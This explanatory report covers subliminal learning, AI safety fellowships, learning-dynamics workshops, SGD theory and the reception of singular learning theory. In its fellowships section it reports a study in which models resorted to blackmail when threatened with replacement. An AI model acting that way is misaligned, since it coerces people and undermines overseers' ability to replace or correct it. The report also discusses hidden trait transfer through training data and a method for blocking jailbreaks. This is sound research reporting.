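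Blank and colleagues offer an explanation that covers prompted teachers. A prompt about loving cats shifts the model's internal activations in a particular direction, which they call a steering vector. The shift makes the model talk about cats, but it also has meaningless side effects on the numbers the model generates. A student can learn to reproduce these side effects by making the same shift, which makes it prefer cats too. Another model's shift would have different side effects, which explains why the trait doesn't transfer between models.

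They tested this on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and a smaller Gemma model. As the students trained, their activations moved towards the teacher's vector, while those of a control student trained on numbers from an unprompted model stayed almost unaligned with it. Cancelling the student's shift removed more than half of the trait. The explanation also predicts which traits students will not learn. In Qwen, adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not make the original model prefer those animals, and students did not learn to prefer them from numbers either.

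The steering explanation is incomplete, as Blank and colleagues acknowledge, but it makes more specific predictions than the theorem. Their results also complicate applying the theorem to language models. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, but in their experiments the preference was transmitted with Adam and not with plain SGD. Adam, a common optimizer, adjusts the step size separately for each weight, which can turn the student's step away from the teacher's and break the guarantee. Blank and colleagues mention that another group got SGD to work by tuning its settings, but they could not reproduce that result.

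Subliminal learning also failed in three models when Blank and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights. It worked when they used LoRA, a method that needs less compute and trains only a small set of added parameters. An alarming result in one training setup may therefore not appear in another, though the effect still matters because many developers use LoRA.

The choice of trait also matters. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested whether GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, could pass on a love of an animal by paraphrasing ordinary text. Two of the five preferences transferred strongly, two weakly and one not measurably. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher with a favourite colour sometimes increased the student's preference for a related colour more than for its own. If traits map almost randomly to numbers, as Hadley and Gultepe suggest, there is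 no reason to expect this. The steering explanation might account for it if the vectors for similar colours point in similar directions.

The effect may not require a student to train on the teacher's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model with a trait only scored the student's answers, and the student learned from the scores. The trait transferred in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment.

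These results support part of the case for a science of deep learning in *You Are What You Eat*, which argues that developers align models by choosing their data. Here, developers can't tell what a model will learn just by reading the data, because that also depends on the model's starting weights. They can at least record which model produced the data and, if they have any doubts about that model, avoid training a copy of it on the data.

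### Programmers before mathematicians

Anthropic asks for fluent Python, a strong technical background and the ability to implement ideas quickly. It lists mathematics and physics among suitable backgrounds and says people from both have done well. Applicants don't need a doctorate, publications or machine learning experience. OpenAI also puts research ability above credentials, but the backgrounds it lists are computer science, social science, cybersecurity, privacy and human–computer interaction.

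Iliad selects for mathematical strength and can teach programming afterwards. Anthropic's fellows have four months to produce something public, so they need to be able to start running experiments almost immediately. A geometer who programs well could get into either, but one who doesn't would have a much better chance at Iliad and might be more useful there, since Anthropic describes its projects as empirical.

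The subliminal learning paper suggests that this emphasis doesn't entirely exclude theory. Its theorem needs only calculus and linear algebra, and the hard part was probably noticing the effect. A better problem for a mathematician is to explain how the alignment lasts over many steps, or why the optimizer matters so much. Most of the people working on that are outside the fellowship.

### What a laboratory adds

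Laboratory fellowships offer less of an advantage in models and computing than one would expect. Anthropic's fellows mainly use open models and public interfaces, and OpenAI's fellows get credits for its models but no access to internal systems. MATS offers slightly more money for computing than either laboratory. Much of this subject is open to people without a laboratory's backing, since the follow-up work on subliminal learning came from places such as Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, and Kitkana is an independent researcher.

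A better argument for these fellowships is their mentors, who at Anthropic include Jan Leike, Nicholas Carlini and Samuel Marks. They can tell a newcomer which experiments are worth running and what others have already tried, and they can get the laboratory to use a fellow's results. One fellow developed a method that blocks whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) after seeing only a few examples, and Anthropic says this became a key part of the protections on its more capable models. Fellows have also shared knowledge outside the company by releasing tools that let others trace the steps a model takes to reach an answer.

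However, the employer largely sets the questions. Anthropic wants projects that fit its research priorities, and its mentors propose them. Fellows have still published results that are uncomfortable for the industry. In one study, they tested 16 models from several laboratories in simulated companies and found that models from different laboratories sometimes resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement. Little suggests, then, that Anthropic allows only flattering conclusions. It is much harder to know which projects nobody proposed, and work on SLT could easily be among them.

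Anthropic also hires many of its fellows. It looks for applicants interested in working there full-time, and if 35 per cent of 200 fellows did so, that would be 70 people. This helps Anthropic's safety research, and some of the 70 would probably have joined a laboratory anyway. But it leaves fewer people to check the laboratories from outside or to supervise newcomers at programmes such as MATS and Iliad. Mathematicians who want their colleagues to stay out of AI companies would also see this as a drawback, even if the jobs are in safety.

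The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) criticises OpenAI's fellowship on different grounds. It notes that OpenAI announced the programme hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams, and that the programme keeps outside researchers separate from the company instead of rebuilding safety work inside it. The timing is weak evidence that the fellowship was a response to the report, since a programme with a partner, a budget and an application form takes more than a few hours to arrange. This separation is a more serious problem, because fellows without access to internal systems can study OpenAI's products but not how it trains its models.

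## Workshops on learning dynamics at the main machine-learning conferences

Conference workshops take anonymous submissions from anyone, whereas fellowship mentors choose their fellows and often the projects too. Workshops are therefore a better place to find out whether researchers outside the safety community care about its work on learning. Two workshop series cover the same questions as that community but are not safety projects. High-dimensional Learning Dynamics (HiLD) has been held at ICML every summer since 2023, and Scientific Methods for Understanding Deep Learning was held at NeurIPS in 2024 and ICLR in 2026.

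### HiLD's first three years

Courtney Paquette, a mathematician at McGill University and Google DeepMind, organized the first HiLD with Elliot Paquette, also of McGill, and four others. The four included Andrew Saxe, a deep learning theorist who is now a senior editor of the Alignment Journal. ICML's HiLD programme had 31 posters and no theme beyond the workshop's title.

The second edition, in Vienna in July 2024, had 16 organizers and a theme, "The Emergence of Structure and Reasoning". All the speakers named in the call came from universities. They included the physicist Lenka Zdeborová of EPFL in Lausanne and the neuroscientist Kanaka Rajan of Harvard. ICML's *High-dimensional Learning Dynamics Workshop* page lists 51 posters.

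In 2025 the theme was "Navigating Complexity: Feature Learning Dynamics at Scale", and ICML listed 84 posters. The invited speakers were Yasaman Bahri of Google DeepMind, Reza Gheissari of Northwestern, Florent Krzakala of EPFL, Nathan Srebro of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, and Zhou Fan of Yale.

Most of these people work on statistics, optimization or statistical physics. They tend to choose a model simple enough to solve and study how it behaves as the numbers of weights and examples grow together. Courtney Paquette's work on stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is a good example.

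### How a random path becomes a predictable curve

SGD takes a random path because each step depends on randomly chosen examples. The classical way to remove the randomness is to shrink the steps until the path becomes a smooth descent, but engineers use about the largest steps that work. In *Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes*, Collins-Woodfin, Paquette and colleagues (2023) keep the steps large and make the model bigger instead. They prove that as the number of weights grows, the loss along SGD's path approaches the solution of a system of ordinary differential equations, which contain no randomness.

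Least squares is the simplest case. Suppose a model has to learn d weights, and each example is a list a of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. The correct answer is the sum of these numbers multiplied by the true weights, plus noise of variance v. Let e be the model's weights minus the true ones, and D the squared length of e. The model's error on an example is r = e·a − noise. SGD sees a new example at each step and subtracts (γ/d)ra from the weights, where γ sets the step size. Expanding the square shows that D changes by

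−(2γ/d) r(e·a) + (γ²/d²) r²|a|²

On average, r(e·a) equals D and r² equals D + v, while |a|² is very close to d when d is large. If one unit of time, t, is d steps, then

dD/dt = −2γD + γ²(D + v)

The random part of each step's change is roughly 1/d in size. Over d steps these parts mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 1/√d, which is a thousandth for a model with a million weights. This is why two runs on different examples follow almost the same curve.

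The randomness still matters because it produces the γ² term. Each step corrects the weights in a direction that is mostly irrelevant to the remaining error, and the error this adds grows with the square of the step size. Classical theory drops this term because γ² vanishes faster than γ as steps shrink. Without noise in the answers, D falls like e^(−γ(2−γ)t). The table shows how much of the initial D remains after 3d examples.

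| γ | D remaining | D remaining without the γ² term | Final D if the answers are noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 55% | 0.05v |
| 0.5 | 11% | 5% | 0.33v |
| 1 | 5% | 0.2% | v |
| 1.5 | 11% | 0.01% | 3v |
| 2 | 100% | under 0.001% | grows without limit |

The classical equation works for small steps but is badly wrong for large ones. Training is equally fast with steps of 0.5 and 1.5, but the larger steps leave nine times as much error at the end. This is a practical argument for starting with large steps and then shrinking them.

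Real inputs vary more in some directions than in others. The full theory has an equation for each direction, and the equations interact because an error in any direction adds noise to all of them. In least squares, again without noise in the answers, the weights get closer to the true ones as long as γ is below 2 divided by the average variance across directions. Standard guarantees use the largest variance instead. If 99 per cent of directions have a variance of 0.5 and the rest have a variance of 50.5, the average is 1, so a limit based on the largest variance would be about 50 times too strict.

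Collins-Woodfin and colleagues also tested the role of the average variance in logistic regression, which classifies examples instead of predicting numbers. They varied the largest variance while keeping the average at 1, and SGD always stopped making progress at a γ of about 12. Their theorem identifies the right quantity but is conservative, guaranteeing progress here only up to a γ of 4.

### What happens when SGD reuses its data

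In the derivation above, SGD uses each example only once. Paquette, Lee and colleagues had already solved least squares for SGD with repeated passes over a fixed dataset in *SGD in the Large* (2021). They found a critical step size at which the relationship between step size and learning speed changes abruptly.

For a dataset with four examples per weight, their formulas show that when γ is below about 5.3, the loss approaches its final value at a rate of γ/2 per pass through the data, limited by the slowest direction. Above 5.3, noise limits the rate instead. The rate peaks at about 2.7 just past this boundary and falls to zero at a γ of 8. The critical step size is therefore a good guide to the best step size.

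Paquette and her co-authors call this a phase transition and compare it to freezing, with the step size acting as the temperature. It is a phase transition in the physicist's sense, but it happens when someone changes the step size between runs, whereas transitions in singular learning theory (SLT) happen as the number of examples changes.

The method can produce other practical advice. Paquette's *Hitting the High-D(imensional) Notes*, an abstract for a seminar that was later cancelled, describes a formula for the batch size above which momentum (letting each step continue partly in the direction of the last) speeds up least squares as much as it would with the full dataset.

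### Where the method stops

Collins-Woodfin and colleagues assume Gaussian inputs and a model whose output depends on the input through a small, fixed number of weighted sums. A few very simple neural networks qualify, but transformers don't.

The theorem also covers only a number of steps proportional to d, which excludes some of the sudden learning that interests safety researchers. One example is phase retrieval, the task of recovering a hidden signal from measurements that have lost their plus and minus signs. A random initial guess has an overlap of about 1/√d with the signal. If the overlap were exactly zero, the limiting equations would keep it at that saddle forever. In practice the overlap grows exponentially from its initial value, but SGD needs about d log d steps to escape the saddle. The model appears to learn nothing for a long time and then learns quickly, much like the linear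 network with small initial weights in the Iliad course.

In simulations with 2,000 weights, the equations tracked SGD well here too, although the theorem gave no reason to expect it. So the theory may hold in more cases than the proof covers.

A related approach replaces SGD with a continuous-time random process that has the same statistics. *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions* (2022) applied it to least squares with repeated data, and *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) extends it to networks that multiply each input by its own product of weights. These networks are among the simplest models with more than one layer, so the method is far from handling language models.

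SLT applies in principle to any network, but it describes an ideal Bayesian learner instead of SGD. Paquette and her colleagues prove results about SGD itself, including the effect of step size, but for models far simpler than the ones safety researchers worry about. A mathematician could usefully compare the two theories' predictions on a singular model that both can handle. Diagonal linear networks look like a good candidate, since their products of weights make them singular.

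### Circuits in 2024, scaling laws in 2026

HiLD came closest to the safety community's interests in 2024. In its call for papers that spring, HiLD (2024) argued that researchers had learned enough about the parts inside finished models to go back and study how training produces them, a rationale much like the one for developmental interpretability. The organizers invited papers on the emergence of circuits (the working parts of a network) and capabilities, on phase transitions, and on competition between structures within a network.

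In one talk, Angelica Chen, a doctoral student at New York University, described a common interpretability measure that seems unrelated to a model's performance at the end of training but affects what the model learns near the beginning. Anyone who looked only at the finished model would dismiss the measure. Her result is good evidence for studying how models develop during training, and it came from outside the SLT group. Another talk described a phase transition in a toy model of attention, between relying on the meaning of words and relying on their position.

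Stella Biderman, who runs the open research group EleutherAI, gave a more critical talk. She has worked on both theory and training language models. She said that theorists often hope to help people train models better, but that their work commonly falls short because of how they scope and design it, even when the research is good. The same criticism could apply to much of SLT, whose supporters also hope that developers will eventually use it.

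HiLD gave one of its three best-paper awards to *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, by George Wang, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and two others. The other winners also studied the geometry of the loss. One, by Behrooz Tahmasebi and colleagues, starts from a flaw in common measures of sharpness, or how steeply the loss rises around a solution. Rescaling a network's weights can change these measures without changing what the network computes.

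For a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, with a squared loss and a correct product of 6, the usual measure of sharpness is w₁² + w₂². It is 37 at (1, 6) and 13 at (2, 3), though both settings compute the same function. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is 1/2 at both. The third winner, by Derek Lim and colleagues, studied the effect of removing some of the symmetries that let different weights compute the same function. They found, for instance, that a straight line of good solutions could join two separately trained networks without first matching up their neurons. People at HiLD were therefore already working on problems to which the LLC offers an answer, which helps explain the award.

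The call from HiLD (2025) kept the same list of topics, but the organizers replaced most of it in 2026. ICML's *High Dimensional Learning Dynamics* page lists Elliot Paquette and Inbar Seroussi as organizers and "the Science of Scaling" as the subject of the workshop, which took place in Seoul on 10 July. In the call from HiLD (2026), the organizers asked for work on how the loss depends on the amounts of data and computing, and on how the optimizer and architecture affect this. The topics still include the geometry of the loss, but no longer include circuits or emergent behaviours. The organizers also banned papers written entirely by AI.

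Under a scaling law, the loss falls as a power of the resources used. If the avoidable part of the loss is proportional to the number of weights to the power −0.1, halving it takes about 1,000 times as many weights. The exponents are regular enough to use in planning a training run, but theorists can't yet derive them in general from the data and the optimizer. HiLD's methods are well suited to this problem because they work best on very large systems.

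Work on scaling laws is less useful for safety, because a scaling law predicts the average loss, and a model can acquire a dangerous behaviour that hardly affects the average. The work also directly interests the people who build the largest models, whom the organizers invited. Murfet's worry that theory might help capabilities more than safety applies more strongly to this work than to most of SLT.

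By then, interpretability researchers could go to the Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability instead, and ICML scheduled its third edition for the same day as HiLD. The previous edition, at NeurIPS in 2025, attracted more than 600 people, and the workshop's organizers explicitly mention safety. Another workshop that day covered symmetries in the weights of networks. These other workshops may be why HiLD could narrow its subject, but nobody could spend the whole day at both HiLD and the interpretability workshop.

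### The argument for experiments

The Scientific Methods workshop's organizers, led by Zahra Kadkhodaie and Florentin Guth of New York University and the Flatiron Institute, criticize theory for a different reason. They argue in the Science of DL Workshop's *Workshop description* that mathematicians can usually prove things only about oversimplified networks. They propose that researchers instead use the ordinary scientific method, forming hypotheses about real networks and designing controlled experiments that could refute them.

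Their best example is an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which refuted the idea that networks generalize because they can't fit random labels. The networks fit random labels perfectly. The experiment involved no theorem or record score, but theorists had to look for another explanation. Other examples are the discoveries of scaling laws and the edge of stability, which both began as observations and gave theorists something to explain.

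The organizers say that such studies are underappreciated because reviewers know how to judge a proof or a better benchmark score, while the criteria for judging an experiment that only explains something are still developing. The argument is plausible, but their own examples don't support it well. The random-labels paper won a best-paper award at ICLR in 2017, and a later example, the lottery ticket hypothesis, won one in 2019, so reviewers can evidently recognize a spectacular experiment. The organizers' case depends on the many modest experiments, which are harder to find because some were never published.

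There had been similar workshops before. ICML held one on identifying and understanding deep learning phenomena in 2019, and from 2020 to 2023 the "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" workshops at NeurIPS welcomed well-designed studies that did not produce the expected improvement.

Under the Science of DL Workshop's 2026 *Call for Papers*, a paper should conduct, use or inform experiments on real data, and can be at most four pages long. It might test a hypothesis, report a new regularity or reproduce an earlier result. The option to submit replications is valuable for SLT because the Alignment Journal had no plans to publish them. Somebody who independently repeated the stagewise training experiments could submit the result here, whether or not it agreed with the original.

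### An experiment on attention

The organizers wanted work like *softmax is not enough (for sharp out-of-distribution)*, one of the contributed talks at NeurIPS in 2024. In it, Petar Veličković, Christos Perivolaropoulos, Federico Barbero and Razvan Pascanu examined whether a transformer can keep its attention on a single item as the number of items grows.

An attention head gives each item a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1, with each share proportional to e raised to the item's score. Suppose there are n items and the best one scores at most g more than any other. Its share is then at most

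eᵍ / (eᵍ + n − 1)

With g = 5, this is 94 per cent for 10 items, 13 per cent for 1,000 and 0.15 per cent for 100,000. In a trained network, g can't keep growing to offset this, because the weights are fixed and the inputs stay within some range. A head that picks out one item almost perfectly in training must therefore spread its attention across many items when the set is large enough.

The researchers trained a small network to find the largest item in a set, then gave it bigger sets than it had trained on. Its attention spread out as the argument predicts. As a partial remedy, they proposed sharpening the softmax when the network runs.

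Safety researchers want to predict a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from its internal structure, and this is a small example. Tests on sets of the original size would not have revealed the problem. The prediction is that focus must eventually fail, but the length at which it fails depends on g, which researchers have to measure in each model. A large model may also have other ways to find the item, since it has many heads and layers.

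### A prize for useful understanding

For 2026 the organizers added a competition. According to the Science of DL Workshop's *Challenge* page, authors could enter by adding a page to their paper that explained which model they were studying, what they had learned about it and how others might use the results. Three area chairs judged the importance of the model and how much the work could improve its design, its performance or people's understanding of it. Entrants could describe a concrete way to achieve an improvement instead of demonstrating one. The winners got to give a talk of about ten minutes.

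The competition is slightly at odds with the workshop's purpose, which is to honour work that doesn't improve performance. It makes more sense as a response to the kind of criticism Biderman made at HiLD, because it requires scientists to say who might use their findings. Safety would be a natural use, but the organizers' examples are a better image compressor and a better predictor of physical systems. An entry showing how to stop a model from learning a harmful behaviour would probably qualify, though the rules don't encourage such work.

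The 2026 edition was a full-day workshop at ICLR in Rio de Janeiro on 26 April. The keynote speakers included Jeremy Cohen, who had led the work on the edge of stability, and David Bau, an interpretability researcher at Northeastern University. The title of Bau (2026), *Reading Science Back Out of AI*, reverses the workshop's theme of using scientific methods to understand deep learning. The new organizers included Jamie Simon, first author of *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Science of DL Workshop, *Workshop on Scientific Methods for Understanding Deep Learning*, 2026).

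### How many papers came from the safety community

The programmes for four of these editions list author names for 240 posters but no affiliations, so the counts below include only posters with authors whose connection to Timaeus, MATS or another part of the safety community is well known. The true numbers are probably somewhat higher.

| Edition | Posters | Posters with safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
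| HiLD 2023 | 31 | 0 |
| HiLD 2024 | 51 | 1 |
| HiLD 2025 | 84 | 2 |
| Scientific Methods 2024 | 74 | 6 |

That makes nine posters, or just under 4 per cent. All three at HiLD are by Hoogland and various colleagues. The first was the 2024 prizewinner. Of the later two, one was on Bayesian influence functions and the other used related tools to study the complexity of data and the structures that networks learn.

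Six posters in the programme of NeurIPS's *Scientific Methods for Understanding Neural Networks* workshop come from Neel Nanda (two), Stefan Heimersheim (two), Lee Sharkey and David Krueger, each with co-authors. Timaeus's leaders don't appear in the programme. Most of the six posters are about sparse autoencoders, which split a finished model's activations into parts that people may be able to interpret. So the safety researchers who study training went to HiLD, while those who take finished models apart went to Scientific Methods, even though its organizers also asked for work on training. Another poster, on how structure develops in transformers that sort lists, is close in subject to developmental interpretability.

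Safety is even rarer as a stated reason for doing the work. None of the calls for papers mentions it. Of the 158 titles on the 2024 Scientific Methods and 2025 HiLD programmes, only one contains the word, in the phrase "safety critical evaluations", which usually refers to uses such as medicine where errors are dangerous. "Alignment" appears in two titles, where it means that mathematical objects point in similar directions. Titles are a crude test, since authors often give their motives in the introduction. For example, one HiLD poster proves a result about weak-to-strong generalization, in which a model learns from a less capable teacher. OpenAI's safety researchers made that problem popular as a way to study scalable oversight, but the poster's title doesn't mention this connection.

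The programmes list only accepted papers, so these numbers don't show that other researchers rejected the safety community's work. Three accepted papers at HiLD would be an excellent result for Timaeus if it had submitted three, but a poor one if it had submitted 20. The low counts could reflect how few people in the safety community study learning.

Acceptance is modest evidence for a paper's claims. HiLD's reviewers read at most five pages plus supplementary material, and its organizers invite work in progress. Neither series publishes formal proceedings, and both accept papers that are still under review elsewhere. Acceptance therefore means that some reviewers found the idea interesting and saw no obvious mistake. They would not have rerun the experiments or checked that an estimated LLC was close to the true one. Acceptance is somewhat more informative because submissions are anonymous,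 so reviewers weren't supposed to know that an author was a friend or belonged to a movement they disliked.

The 2024 award counts for more because HiLD chose only three winners from about 50 papers, and most of its organizers had no stake in SLT. They evidently thought that dividing a transformer's training into stages was among the best work they had seen that year. Their judgment covers that one paper, which later appeared in a journal, but not Watanabe's theory as a whole or its use in alignment.

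Invitations are a better sign of what a field considers central, because organizers choose the speakers. None of the invited speakers at HiLD in 2024 or 2025, or at either Scientific Methods workshop, is known mainly for SLT. The closest ties between the two communities are individuals such as Saxe and Simon, who were established in deep learning theory before they came to see safety as one of its uses.

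## How peer reviewers and critics received singular learning theory

Workshop reviewers read only a few pages, but three of the main papers on singular learning theory (SLT) have also been through full peer review. All three appeared in 2025: one at AISTATS (a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics), one in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), and one at ICLR. Each depends on estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC). The most detailed outside criticism is older and comes from a safety researcher who doubted that the LLC could explain generalization even if researchers could measure it perfectly.

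### How to estimate the coefficient

Mathematicians can calculate the learning coefficient exactly only for fairly simple models. For other models, Edmund Lau and his co-authors proposed an estimator in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. It works as follows:

1. Start from the trained weights and record their loss.
2. Take many small gradient steps, adding random noise to each and pulling the weights gently back towards where they started.
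3. Average the loss over the weights visited along the way.
4. Subtract the loss at the trained weights, and multiply the difference by n/log n, where n is the number of examples.

The noise pushes the weights toward higher loss, and the gradient brings them back down. If many directions leave the function unchanged, much of the noise moves the weights along those directions and the average loss hardly rises. The sampler's temperature is set so that the average loss should exceed the minimum by about λ log n / n, so multiplying that excess by n/log n recovers λ.

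For example, a regular two-parameter model might have an excess loss of w₁² + w₂². With 10,000 examples, n/log n is about 1,086, and a perfect sampler would find an average excess loss of 0.00092. Multiplying them gives 1, the correct coefficient.

Deep linear networks are a good test because mathematicians know their exact coefficients. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) accurately estimated the coefficients of such networks with up to 100 million parameters. They also found that rescaling the weights without changing the network's function left the estimate unchanged, as it should.

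Lau and his co-authors first posted their paper in August 2023, with a different title and more emphasis on the mathematics. They revised it in September 2024, and it appeared at AISTATS in 2025. The published version covers image models and transformer language models as well as the large linear networks. Panickssery and Vaintrob used the estimator before the paper had passed peer review, at the Melbourne hackathon within two months of the first version. In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* they describe the coefficient as the number of weights that a network has to guess correctly.

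### Why its accuracy is disputed

For a large transformer, researchers can only check whether the estimates are stable and whether they agree with other measurements, such as those from compression. The estimates also depend on the sampler's settings. The weights may move to a different solution if the pull towards the starting point is too weak, while too strong a pull keeps them so close that the estimate comes out too low. Training often stops before it reaches a minimum, so the sampler sometimes finds weights with a lower loss than the trained ones. This can make the estimate negative, although a true learning coefficient can't be.

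Even with a perfect sampler, the estimate can be wrong when n is finite. In the other two-parameter example, where the excess loss is w₁²w₂² and the best settings form a cross, the true coefficient is 0.5. If the sampler explores the whole square of possible settings, the estimate is 0.39 with 10,000 examples and 0.42 with a million. The estimator ignores the log log n term in the free energy formula, and the resulting error shrinks very slowly as n grows.

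Dmitry Vaintrob makes a broader objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts that SLT is exactly right once there is enough data, but points out that with less data its errors can be very large in a model with many parameters, perhaps exponentially large. The exact result also requires exact degeneracy, which a real network may only approximate.

For example, suppose a model has one weight, w, and its excess loss is w⁴ + 0.001w². The w² term dominates very near the minimum, so the exact learning coefficient is 0.5. Further out, the w⁴ term dominates, and that term alone would give a coefficient of 0.25. A perfect sampler would return about 0.26 with 10,000 examples and would need about two billion to return 0.49.

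The estimate of 0.26 is arguably the more useful number, because it describes the landscape at the scale that 10,000 examples can resolve. But Watanabe's theorem about the limit no longer justifies the estimate, so experiments have to justify using it.

*When does the local learning coefficient track circuit*, a forum post on one such experiment, found changes in the LLC too noisy to measure a network's progress on their own, and recommends using them only to confirm what other measures show. It also warns that a measure that works at one point in training may reflect the quirks of that particular solution. This is one unreviewed test, but the reviewed papers similarly compare the LLC with other evidence about a network.

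### Stages in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues studied a language model with about three million parameters, trained on part of a large text collection called the Pile, and a model with about 50,000 parameters that learned linear regression from examples in its input. They chose these tasks because both models learn to use examples in their input, which is probably the best-known case of new structure appearing during training.

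They used changes in the LLC to divide training into periods, then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure during each one. The LLC estimate uses only the loss and the weights, so it is informative if the periods match changes that other researchers would recognise. A match is less informative if there are many measures to choose from, because a network changes throughout training and some measure will probably change in any period.

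The claims in "The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning" became more cautious as the paper went through review. Hoogland and colleagues first released it under that title in February 2024, marked as under review, with two methods for finding stages. In the workshop version that won an award at HiLD that summer, Wang and colleagues wrote that training divides into "discrete developmental stages" and stressed the "crucial role" of the geometry. In the version that TMLR published in 2025, they describe "distinct periods" and claim only "suggestive evidence" that degeneracy and development are linked.

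TMLR asks reviewers to judge whether the evidence supports a paper's claims rather than how important the claims are. Such a process would encourage the softer wording, though the researchers may have chosen it themselves. The softer wording also describes the result better, because two things that change at the same time in two small models may well be connected, but the timing doesn't show that one causes the other.

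### Measuring one attention head at a time

The ordinary LLC gives one number for a whole network. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) made it more specific in two ways in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They let the sampler change only one component's weights, and they measured the loss on a particular kind of data, such as computer code.

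For example, in a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, changing w₁ alone has no effect on the output if w₂ is 0, so the refined coefficient of w₁ is 0. If w₂ is 3, changing w₁ does affect the output, and its coefficient is 1/2. A refined coefficient can therefore show when a component starts to affect the model's predictions, even if the component's own weights haven't changed.

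Wang and colleagues applied this to the attention heads of a two-layer attention-only transformer. The heads diverged during training and settled into separate roles, with some specializing in particular kinds of data. The researchers also found a previously unidentified circuit, which they called the multigram circuit because it handles common combinations of tokens, including tokens that aren't next to each other.

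Finding a new circuit is better evidence for the method than finding a familiar one, because the researchers can't have tuned the method until it gave the expected answer. But the model has only two layers, without the usual processing between them, so it is much simpler than a commercial language model. Other researchers would also need to confirm that the circuit does what the paper claims.

The paper went online in October 2024, and ICLR listed it as a poster for the following April. Acceptance at ICLR is an achievement, though not a rare one. Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary* counts 3,703 acceptances among 11,672 submissions that year, or 32 per cent. Authors withdrew about a quarter of the submissions, many of them with low scores. Of the papers that were either accepted or rejected, 43 per cent were accepted.

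The publication pages for these three papers give the decisions but not the reviewers' scores and objections, which ICLR and TMLR post separately on OpenReview. The decisions show that reviewers at three established venues thought the work sound enough to publish. None of the papers depends on the claim that SLT explains why networks generalize or that it will make AI safer, so acceptance doesn't show that the reviewers believed either one.

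### A polynomial that prefers the wrong answer

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) criticizes the theory's claim about generalization. Joar Skalse had attended the Berkeley summit that June and had earlier researched why networks generalize. He thought the safety community was overrating SLT.

The argument Skalse disputes starts from Watanabe's result that the posterior comes to favour solutions with a low learning coefficient. These solutions use fewer effective parameters, so they should be simple functions, and simple functions tend to generalize well. Skalse accepts the mathematics but denies that a low coefficient guarantees a simple function.

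His counterexample is a model with 15 weights that learns polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Suppose the only data point is x = 1, y = 1. The simplest function through it is the constant 1, but x⁴ fits equally well. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient because more of the weights can change without changing the function, so the model will prefer x⁴ even though it is more complicated.

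He is right about the preference but not quite about the coefficient. If the inputs are spread over an interval, the loss depends on the error in each of the five terms. Each term adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient, whether it is a single weight or a product of several, for the same reason that w₁²w₂² has a coefficient of 1/2. The constant 1 and x⁴ therefore both have a coefficient of 5/2, but the multiplicity is 7 for the constant and 11 for x⁴. A higher multiplicity also lowers the free energy, so the posterior prefers x⁴.

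A direct calculation gives the same answer. The last five weights have to multiply to about 1 to represent the constant 1, and to about 0 to represent x⁴. A product near 0 is much easier to get because only one of the weights needs to be small. If every weight ranges from −2 to 2 and the product must be within 0.01 of its target, 0 is about 50 times as easy to hit as 1. The other weights don't affect the comparison.

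Daniel Murfet agreed that models like this exist but didn't think they contradicted SLT. In his view, Skalse was thinking of something like the length of the shortest program for a function, which doesn't depend on any particular model. The learning coefficient measures how hard it is to improve a nearly correct setting of one model's weights. With a coefficient of λ, halving the tolerated error takes λ more bits of precision. Depending on how the model is built, that can be few bits near a function that looks complicated and many near one that looks simple.

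Patrick Forré, a machine-learning professor at the University of Amsterdam, similarly argued that the coefficient takes account of how the model turns weights into predictions, so a strangely built model naturally gives strange answers. He suggested that the post's title should instead say that deep learning researchers are interested in something other than what SLT currently provides.

Skalse replied that this was exactly his complaint. The theorems show that a learner does well by the standards of its own prior, which is reassuring only if the prior suits the problems people face.

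### Why neural networks in particular?

Murfet then separated two questions. The first is how a model can generalize at all when it has more weights than classical statistics would allow. He thought SLT came close to answering this, apart from doubts about infinite data and about how training relates to the posterior. The second is why neural networks, out of all such models, generalize well on real data, which he said SLT was far from answering.

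An answer would need facts specific to neural networks, and SLT had few. Murfet listed old results on tanh networks, newer bounds for shallow ReLU networks, and forthcoming work by Aoyagi on deep linear networks, whose coefficient stays bounded regardless of the number of layers. Nobody could say what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models, or what makes a dataset "natural". Skalse said he could not have described his own criticism better.

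Murfet still thought SLT narrowed the problem. If a learner draws its weights at random from the posterior, its expected excess error on new data is about (λ + ν)/n, where ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the predictions vary across the posterior. The question then becomes why networks trained on natural data have a low λ and ν. Skalse agreed that this was progress but expected to learn more by directly studying which functions a network's weights tend to produce.

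They also agreed that SLT's supporters had oversold it. Hoogland had written an introduction called "Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick", and Liam Carroll, who co-wrote the paper on stages, had written "Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor". Murfet found both fairly careful in the details, but he said the criticism of the messaging was fair, because he had met people at the Berkeley summit and elsewhere who believed that SLT had solved the puzzle about neural networks. Carroll replied that almost nobody had heard of SLT when he wrote his introduction, so it made sense to get people's attention first and explain the details later. He also thought Skalse was criticizing SLT's proponents and not Watanabe, who makes no claims about deep learning in practice.

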